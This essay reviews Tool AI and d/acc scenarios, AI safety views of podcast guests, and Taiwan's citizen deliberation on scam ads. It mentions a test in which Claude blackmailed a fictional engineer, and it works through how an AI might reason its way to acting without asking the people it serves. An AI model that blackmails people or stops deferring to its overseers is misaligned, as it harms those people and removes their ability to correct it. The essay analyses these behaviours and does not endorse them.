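Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. This surprised one reader, who had run a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum in which only one of 39 votes went to banning AI agents. A survey on LessWrong, another forum, had also found little support for a ban. The reader acknowledged that the question implied a permanent ban and that a temporary one might have received more support.

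The two results can be reconciled, because someone can prefer tools and still think a ban on agents would be unworkable or too heavy-handed. Neither group is representative, since the experts had agreed to help with a project about alternatives to AGI and the forum users had chosen to answer a survey.

The project's reply came from the account elteerkers, which is very probably Erkers's. The username contains her surname, and in *Writing about my job* the account's owner described being communications director at Foresight, where Erkers used to work in communication. According to the reply, the experts saw Tool AI as a great solution but mostly an interim one, and might have reacted very differently to locking it in forever. Its appeal was that people could still develop AGI later, after society had adapted to Tool AI and built better systems for handling something more powerful.

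This position is easier to defend than a permanent ban, and close to the idea of viatopia. But an interim restriction needs a test for when it should end, and "better prepared" isn't one. Without a test, the restriction could collapse as soon as a company had a profitable agent to sell, or last for decades because no government wanted to be the one to lift it.

### The d/acc scenario

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a contributor to the second scenario, coined the term d/acc. The project's home page adds a fourth *d*, "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others. This is the same idea as Nielsen's, that the order in which people build things matters. The Tool AI scenario is mostly about what kind of AI people build, while the d/acc scenario is more about who controls the technology and whether a society can withstand a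 shock.

The scenario covers energy, food, science and computing. Communities run microgrids, small networks of solar panels and batteries that normally stay connected to the main grid but can disconnect in a blackout. Some also store hydrogen. AI software predicts demand and moves electricity between the grid, shared batteries and electric cars. Local farms in shipping containers and seed-saving cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture, so people have some food if supply chains fail.

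Scientists, meanwhile, spread their careers across universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as whether a finding will hold up. This is meant to make scientists less dependent on any single institution. The reader who commented on both scenarios thought most scientists would rather specialize.

Privacy technology lets people cooperate without handing over all their data. For example, hospitals could train a shared model by each running the calculations on its own patients' records and sending out only the resulting updates. There would be no central database to steal, but the updates can leak some information, so the hospitals would need further protection. The scenario also relies on coordination technology, a field that includes the online public consultations Audrey Tang championed in Taiwan.

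#### Who pays for resilience

The route to 2035 is clearest for energy, and it depends on profit. Equipment gets cheaper, and local systems earn money by storing cheap power, selling it when prices rise and helping to keep the grid stable. The most successful projects stay connected to the grid and grow with the income from selling services to it. This is one of the better parts of the scenario, because it gives people a reason to build backup systems before a disaster, even if they aren't all worried about one.

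But earning money and keeping a reserve can conflict. Prices tend to be highest when power is scarce, which is also when a blackout is more likely. A battery that has just sold its charge at peak prices is empty if a blackout follows. Communities could set a minimum charge, but the larger the reserve they keep, the less they earn and the weaker the business case becomes.

The reader also pointed out that batteries are far too expensive for storing several days of electricity. An American household uses roughly 30 kilowatt-hours a day, so three days' backup takes 90 kilowatt-hours, or about seven typical home batteries. The reader suggested cheaper options such as pumping water uphill or compressing air, but these work best at large scale, which weakens the case for going local. The reader also doubted small nuclear reactors except in places such as remote Alaska, where communities ship in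 diesel, and warned that growing food under artificial light is inefficient and expensive. These objections concern particular technologies and don't apply to a seed cooperative or an electric car that can power a house.

Petrini and Erkers acknowledge a larger problem. Rich communities can afford several days of backup power, while poorer regions stay exposed to grid failures, which divides society into the "resilient" and the "brittle". The division could get worse if the resilient stopped paying for shared systems. If 100 households split a $100,000 annual bill for maintaining power lines, each pays $1,000. If 40 of them disconnect, the other 60 each pay about $1,667. The scenario keeps microgrids connected, which prevents the worst version of this division, but people who can't afford batteries would still go without them.

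### Can tools provide most of what people want from AGI?

Aguirre thinks they can provide almost everything. This is plausible for much of science, since the hard part of many problems is making a prediction that a person can then test in a laboratory. The claim is weaker where the benefit comes from the AI doing a long job by itself. A small business, for example, may want somebody else to do its accounts rather than advise on them.

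Human approval also takes more work as tools improve. If a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day and each one takes ten minutes to check, the organization needs about 167 hours of checking a day, or 21 people working eight-hour days. If the system becomes ten times as fast, the organization needs more than 200 people, or reviewers start approving recommendations they haven't read.

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion, includes two objections along these lines. Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, notes that a tool's summary of a plan might omit the drawback that matters most to people, or present the plan in the most attractive light. Users who trust the tool are less likely to notice. The other objection is that a highly capable tool will contain its own search and planning processes, which might arrive at dangerous subgoals even if the product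 only gives answers. Aguirre claims only that tools are "probably, in principle" manageable. Narrow tools leave less room for both problems, so a lot depends on how many of the benefits they can provide.

### Would competitors hold back?

AI agents have become much more useful since the project began. Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) and counted how often the work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

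This doesn't refute the claim about benefits, because the index doesn't measure what a professional could do with a good tool. But it does make restraint harder, because a company that refused to use agents was giving up almost nothing on work of this kind in October 2025 and a great deal thirteen months later. The scenario depends on people turning down agents just as agents are starting to be worth using.

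In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2026), Aguirre proposes changing the incentives through legal liability, limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation. For example, suppose an agent saves a company $1 million a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million a year, so if the company were liable for it, it would do better with a tool.

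But a company can't pay more than it has. If this one is worth only $50 million, its own expected loss is 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000, and it still profits from using the agent. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the damages the company can't pay, but no insurer could cover a disaster on the scale that worries Aguirre most. Liability would therefore have to be combined with direct limits on what companies may build.

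National laws also don't bind other countries. Aguirre argues that turning away from AGI would strengthen national security. He has a point if a country couldn't control its own AGI, since winning the race would then gain it little. But a government has to believe that it couldn't control its own system, and trust that its rivals believe the same about theirs. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that Tool AI is a great place to aim for, according to openparliament.ca, but that a "pretty drastic" step may have to come first, an international agreement to stop the race, with monitoring and enforcement.

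Krueger seems right to put an agreement before Tool AI. Tool AI is a sensible way to use the time an agreement would provide, but without one, the countries and companies that choose tools may lose customers to those that don't.

### Does spreading power spread danger?

Tool AI could leave a few companies or governments in charge of all the best tools, and Aguirre accepts that this concentration of power is a real concern. The d/acc scenario addresses this by spreading technology widely. Some technologies are safe to spread this way. Nobody is in more danger if a billion people have air filters that remove viruses, and the same is true of seed banks and most batteries.

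An AI model that can design a virus is different. Suppose one user in ten million would misuse it. The expected number of such users is 0.0001 among 1,000 approved researchers and 100 among a billion members of the public. Defensive technology might stop most of those 100, but a single successful attack could kill millions. Here Aguirre's limits on access conflict with decentralization, and the limits look like the better choice.

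Erkers's September interview covers how the two pathways might be combined, and a combination looks more promising than either alone. Communities could own their batteries, data and ordinary AI tools, while a small number of accountable laboratories handled the models that could help someone make a weapon. Some body would still have to decide which models to restrict to the laboratories, and it could use that authority to shut out competitors. A decentralized society would want that body to publish its reasons and answer to a court that could overrule it.

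## What podcast guests argue about AI, and where they disagree

Most guests on the Existential Hope podcast think AI could make the future much better. They disagree about what would make AI safe, whether people would still run their own societies, and who should set the rules. They nearly always appear separately, so they rarely get the chance to answer one another.

### What makes powerful AI safe?

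Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. According to the Foresight Institute, he thinks the traditional approach of giving an AI system a fixed objective becomes dangerous once the system is more capable than people. If the objective is slightly wrong, people can correct a weak system, but a very capable one might stop them. Russell would instead build an AI whose only goal is to further human interests, but which is uncertain what those interests are. He argued for "provably beneficial" AI of this kind in an earlier interview, the Foresight Institute's *Stuart Russel*.

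The uncertainty gives the AI a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose an AI manages a family's affairs, and a buyer offers far more than the market price for their house. The AI thinks there's an 80% chance that selling would be good for the family (a value of +10) and a 20% chance that they would bitterly regret it (−20). Keeping the house is worth 0.

If the AI sells without asking, the expected value is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −20) = 4. If it asks first, and the family vetoes the sale only when it would be a mistake, the expected value is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8. An AI that cares only about the family's interests will therefore ask. Russell and his colleagues studied a version of this problem, the "off-switch game", in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off.

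The benefit of asking disappears if the AI is certain that the sale is good. Selling at once and asking first are then both worth 10, so even a slight delay would be a reason not to ask. Not asking does no harm if the AI is right, but if it's wrong, the family loses the house.

The benefit of asking also shrinks if the family makes mistakes. Suppose they give the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the sale is good or bad. Asking is then worth 8 − 12*e*. That is 6.8 with a 10% error rate and 4 with an error rate of one in three, the same as selling without asking. If the AI expected a higher error rate than that, it would calculate that selling without asking serves the family better.

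This gets harder as the AI learns. Once it knows the family and is 99% sure that the sale is good, selling at once is worth 9.7 and asking a family that never errs is worth 9.9. An error rate of about 2% now cancels the benefit of asking. An AI that defers at first could gradually stop asking, and each step would look reasonable.

Thorsten Zander, a professor at Brandenburg University of Technology, proposes giving AI better information about what people want. His devices read brain signals from outside the skull, with no effort from the wearer. According to the Foresight Institute, he thinks they may offer the most concrete path to aligning AI with human values. Such a device might detect someone's unease about a decision before they mentioned it. But a first reaction can differ from a considered judgment. The episode also covers the risk that social networks will use people's unconscious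 reactions to manipulate them.

Russell wants more than a good incentive. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he called for "formal mathematical guarantees". Nobody has such a guarantee for a large language model, and it's hard to see what the proof would be about. The AI in the house example has a list of possible values with a probability for each, but developers don't write anything like that into a language model.

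Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, thinks the most important question about AGI is what people will do with it. According to the Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch on How AI Learns from Culture (and Why It Matters)*, he considers the search for the "best" values to give AI a philosophical trap. He would settle for basic agreement about good and bad behavior. Such agreement helps with the question of what an AI should do when people want different things, which Russell's approach leaves open. For example, a couple who disagree about selling their house can still agree that the AI mustn't forge anyone's signature.

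Critch also expects that an advanced AI would likely find killing humans "mean". The best support is that AI learns from human culture, which mostly condemns killing. Language models pick up moral ideas from their training text, as Tice and colleagues found when they added documents about well-behaved AIs.

But an AI could recognize that an act is mean and do it anyway. Claude had learned from the same culture, but it still blackmailed a fictional engineer in Anthropic's test. People also behave worse than their principles. Most people think cruelty to animals is wrong, and most of them eat meat from factory farms. An AI that copied how people treat less powerful creatures, instead of what they write about it, would be alarming. An AI could also do terrible damage without wanting to kill anyone, much as people have wiped out species by clearing land for farms.

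Critch's expectation about what AI will pick up from culture is a reason to think a good outcome is possible, but it's too uncertain to rely on. Critch says the best way to prepare for AGI is to build helpful products today, but if he's wrong about culture, helpful products won't be enough. His example of a good use, automated computer security checks, also depends on who runs them, because a thief could use the same program a company uses to find flaws.

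The two approaches can be combined in an AI that follows firm rules where nearly everyone agrees and asks people about the rest. Beard, who warned against aiming for utopia, leans toward Russell. The Foresight Institute summarizes Beard as saying that an AI with compassion and curiosity about human values may be safer than one with a rigid list of rules.

### Will people keep control of their institutions?

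People might hand over one decision after another to an AI and end up with little say over how they live, even if it does exactly what they ask. One question in Russell's episode is whether the best AI would sometimes leave things to people.

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, thinks people have more control over their lives than ever before, and credits technology. Child mortality is a good example. Marc Canal of the McKinsey Global Institute told the podcast that around 1925, one in five children in Spain died before age five. Parents then could do little about many of the diseases that vaccines and antibiotics now prevent or cure. Crawford wants to extend this control to the climate with what the Foresight Institute describes as a "thermostat for the Earth". His "solutionism" means acknowledging the risks of technology while actively working to solve them.

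David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a former Anthropic researcher, expects AI to break this pattern. He told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the past two or three centuries because the states needed them, and that freedom, private property and self-determination were the most effective way to produce growth. If machines do the work, a government can have growth without free citizens, so people could lose power without anyone staging a coup. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 interview with him takes its title from this idea, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)*.

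Duvenaud said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Taken literally, this is false, because plantation owners needed enslaved people, whose lives were about as bad as lives can be. Being needed protects people when they can also refuse to work. This correction strengthens his argument, because a strike gives workers no leverage once their employer can replace all of them with software.

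A basic income would keep people fed, but they would depend on the government for it. Duvenaud thinks many citizens would feel forced to become full-time activists, since the only way to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give them more. According to the Foresight Institute, he also told Erkers that a basic income could be "Goodharted into absurdity". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. For example, a government might promise everyone enough money for a standard basket of goods. Officials who needed to save money could then keep the promise on paper while replacing fresh vegetables in the basket with canned ones and doctors' appointments with a chatbot.

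Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer at Microsoft Research, also thinks a basic income would be unstable. He proposes paying people for their creative contributions to AI, which he regards as a collaboration between humans rather than an alien intelligence. This would give people bargaining power, but only while AI companies need human contributions. Anthropic already trains its models partly on AI-written stories. If that continues to work, the price of human contributions could fall just when people most need the income.

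Crawford's history can't settle the disagreement, because nearly all of it comes from a time when economies needed human workers. He and Duvenaud also mean different things by control. Someone in 2045 could have excellent health care and thousands of ways to spend the day, but no means of removing the government. Crawford thinks AI may be as significant as the invention of agriculture, which only partly helps his case. Farming eventually supported far more people, but many early farmers had worse diets than hunter-gatherers and lived under kings who taxed them and made them work.

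States support many people who don't work, such as pensioners. Duvenaud could reply that pensioners have votes and working children, and that workers expect to retire one day. Oil states are a closer comparison, because their governments can get rich without much labor from their citizens. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, and it has kept them. Many countries that found oil under weak institutions have done worse. If AI is similar, people should secure their rights before they lose their economic leverage.

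Even people who don't worry about rogue systems have a reason to prefer Tool AI. If companies and governments need human judgment, the people who provide it keep some bargaining power. Erkers has presented the Tool AI and d/acc scenarios to an audience interested in these problems, at a workshop covered in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*.

### Who should decide?

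Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, thinks ordinary citizens should help make the rules for AI. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Tang argues that giving more people access to computing power doesn't by itself make AI democratic. Tang says this approach puts humanity "into the loop of AI", and wants AI "in the loop of humanity" instead. Her plan relies on partnerships between citizens, governments and companies, and on organizations that are neither state nor market.

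Her main example is Taiwan's response to deepfake scam ads in 2024. In the version on the podcast page, the government texted 200,000 random citizens to ask what to do, and 447 of them drafted the legislation. Their proposals became law within months, and by 2025 deepfake ads had fallen by 94%.

#### What Taiwan's citizens did

Much of this is accurate. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, one of the organizers, confirms in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that 447 citizens met online in small groups on March 23, 2024. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law on July 16, and large advertising platforms must now verify who their advertisers are. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* adds that platforms have strict deadlines for taking down ads and must publish annual transparency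 reports.

But "drafted" overstates what the citizens did. They discussed several policy options on AI and false information in general, including forged media and deepfakes. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* describes them weighing self-regulation by platforms against government oversight. Tang has made the more modest claim that the government translated people's ideas into law.

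The group wasn't a perfect cross-section of Taiwan, though Tang has described its members as statistically representative in occupation, gender and location, among other things. According to Participedia, a database of public participation projects, digital practitioners made up 12 of the 44 discussion groups, surely far more than their share of the population. The 447 participants were also only about 0.2% of the people texted, and people who give up an afternoon to discuss AI policy probably care about it more than their neighbors do. Participedia reports that 436 of the 447 attended the whole event and completed surveys before and after it.

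#### Did scam ads fall by 94%?

Tang says the figure covers ads that impersonate people in the 12 months after the law took effect. The closest official numbers are the ministry's estimates that fake celebrity ads fell from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 by June 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). That is a drop of at least 96%, larger than the one Tang describes, so Tang's figure is plausible.

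The celebrity count covers only one kind of scam ad. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026), Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, about 88,000 a week. A scammer who switches from using a tycoon's face to advertising a fake investment club is no longer included in the celebrity count but can still defraud people. A ministry official acknowledged in the Taipei Times report that scammers' tactics were still evolving.

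It's also hard to tell what caused the drop. The ministry credited its own AI scanning, but the government had begun to enforce the law too. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the government fined Meta NT$16 million, about US$533,000, in two stages that May and June. The second, much larger fine came after the ministry had announced the drop, so that fine can't have caused it, but the threat of fines might have.

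Taiwan's experience shows that a government can consult hundreds of citizens about a technical problem and pass a related law within four months, but the law might have reduced the number of ads just as well without the consultation. A comparison with a similar country that imposed the same rules without consulting its citizens would help show whether the consultation made a difference. The consultation may have mattered more for public trust, since people are more likely to accept rules about online content if other citizens have asked for them.

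Scam ads are also an unusually easy subject, because almost nobody outside the business defends them. Agreeing on whether to restrict AGI is much harder, because a lot of money is at stake and other countries are involved. Still, Taylor Dee Hawkins, who campaigns for long-term policy in Australia, told the podcast that people's answers become remarkably similar when they are asked what they want for their communities in 50 years instead of today. Some of that agreement may come from the vagueness of the answers, since two people who both want safe, prosperous towns can still disagree about whether to build AGI.

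#### Votes for employees

Elle Griffin, a writer researching ideal societies for a utopian novel, would give the deciding vote to employees of AI companies. According to the Foresight Institute, she thinks the employees who write the code may be better at preventing unethical shortcuts than investors or nonprofit boards. Employees are often the first to know when a company skips a safety test, and they can understand what the test was for, whereas a panel of citizens would have to rely on what the company told it.

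There is some evidence that employees would use a vote to slow AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But employees also have a financial stake in going faster. Someone with $2 million in company shares would lose $200,000 if a delayed release cut the share price by 10%.

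OpenAI's employees have already overruled its nonprofit board in practice. When the board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Rightly or wrongly, they sided with management against the board that was supposed to restrain it.

Griffin also admires Mondragon, a large group of worker-owned Spanish cooperatives that runs its own university and unemployment insurance. Worker control makes most sense when the workers suffer the consequences of their mistakes. Mondragon's worker-owners lose money if their factory makes bad washing machines, but if an AI company releases a model that helps someone make a weapon, most of the victims will never have worked there. Giving employees a vote would be a useful check on executives, but people outside the company also need a say, and Tang's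 approach at least tries to give them one.

### Who the podcast leaves out

The podcast released 32 episodes from Aguirre's in August 2025 to Russell's in 2026. Many had little to do with AI governance and covered subjects such as nuclear energy, chronic disease and self-help. Google DeepMind was well represented, with two current staff members in one episode and Dorothy Chou, who ran its Public Engagement Lab for nine years, in another. Tang and Hawkins were among the few guests from outside North America and Europe, and almost every guest seemed to work in a rich country.

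Many guests also share the program's premise. In *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*, Labenz reintroduced his episode to his own listeners and repeated that a positive vision for the future is the scarcest resource. None of the 32 episodes features a call center worker worried about their job, who might disagree.

Some guests want strict limits on AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who came on before this run of episodes, argued that nobody can control superintelligent systems indefinitely and that AI should stay narrow. Aguirre holds a similar view, and Russell signed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. All three fit the podcast well because they also propose something to build, whether narrow AI, tools or provably beneficial systems.

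None of the 32 episode descriptions presents a guest whose main message is that AI development should stop. But three weeks before his Existential Hope episode, Aguirre appeared on the Clearer Thinking podcast, where the questions included whether people should completely stop working toward superintelligence and how hard a global ban would be. A program about hopeful futures may reasonably prefer guests who want to build something, but its listeners then hear much more about how to develop AI well than about whether to continue developing it.

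An argument for stopping AI development can also be hopeful. Suppose the current path has a 50% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 50% chance of leading to one worth nothing. A long halt might raise the chance of the good future to 70% but lower its value to 95, because people would die waiting for cures that AI could have found. The expected value would rise from 50 to 0.7 × 95 = 66.5. If the halt raised the chance only to 52%, the expected value would be 49.4, slightly worse than carrying on. Crawford and a committed advocate of a halt would probably disagree about all these numbers, and an episode with both of them would let listeners hear why.
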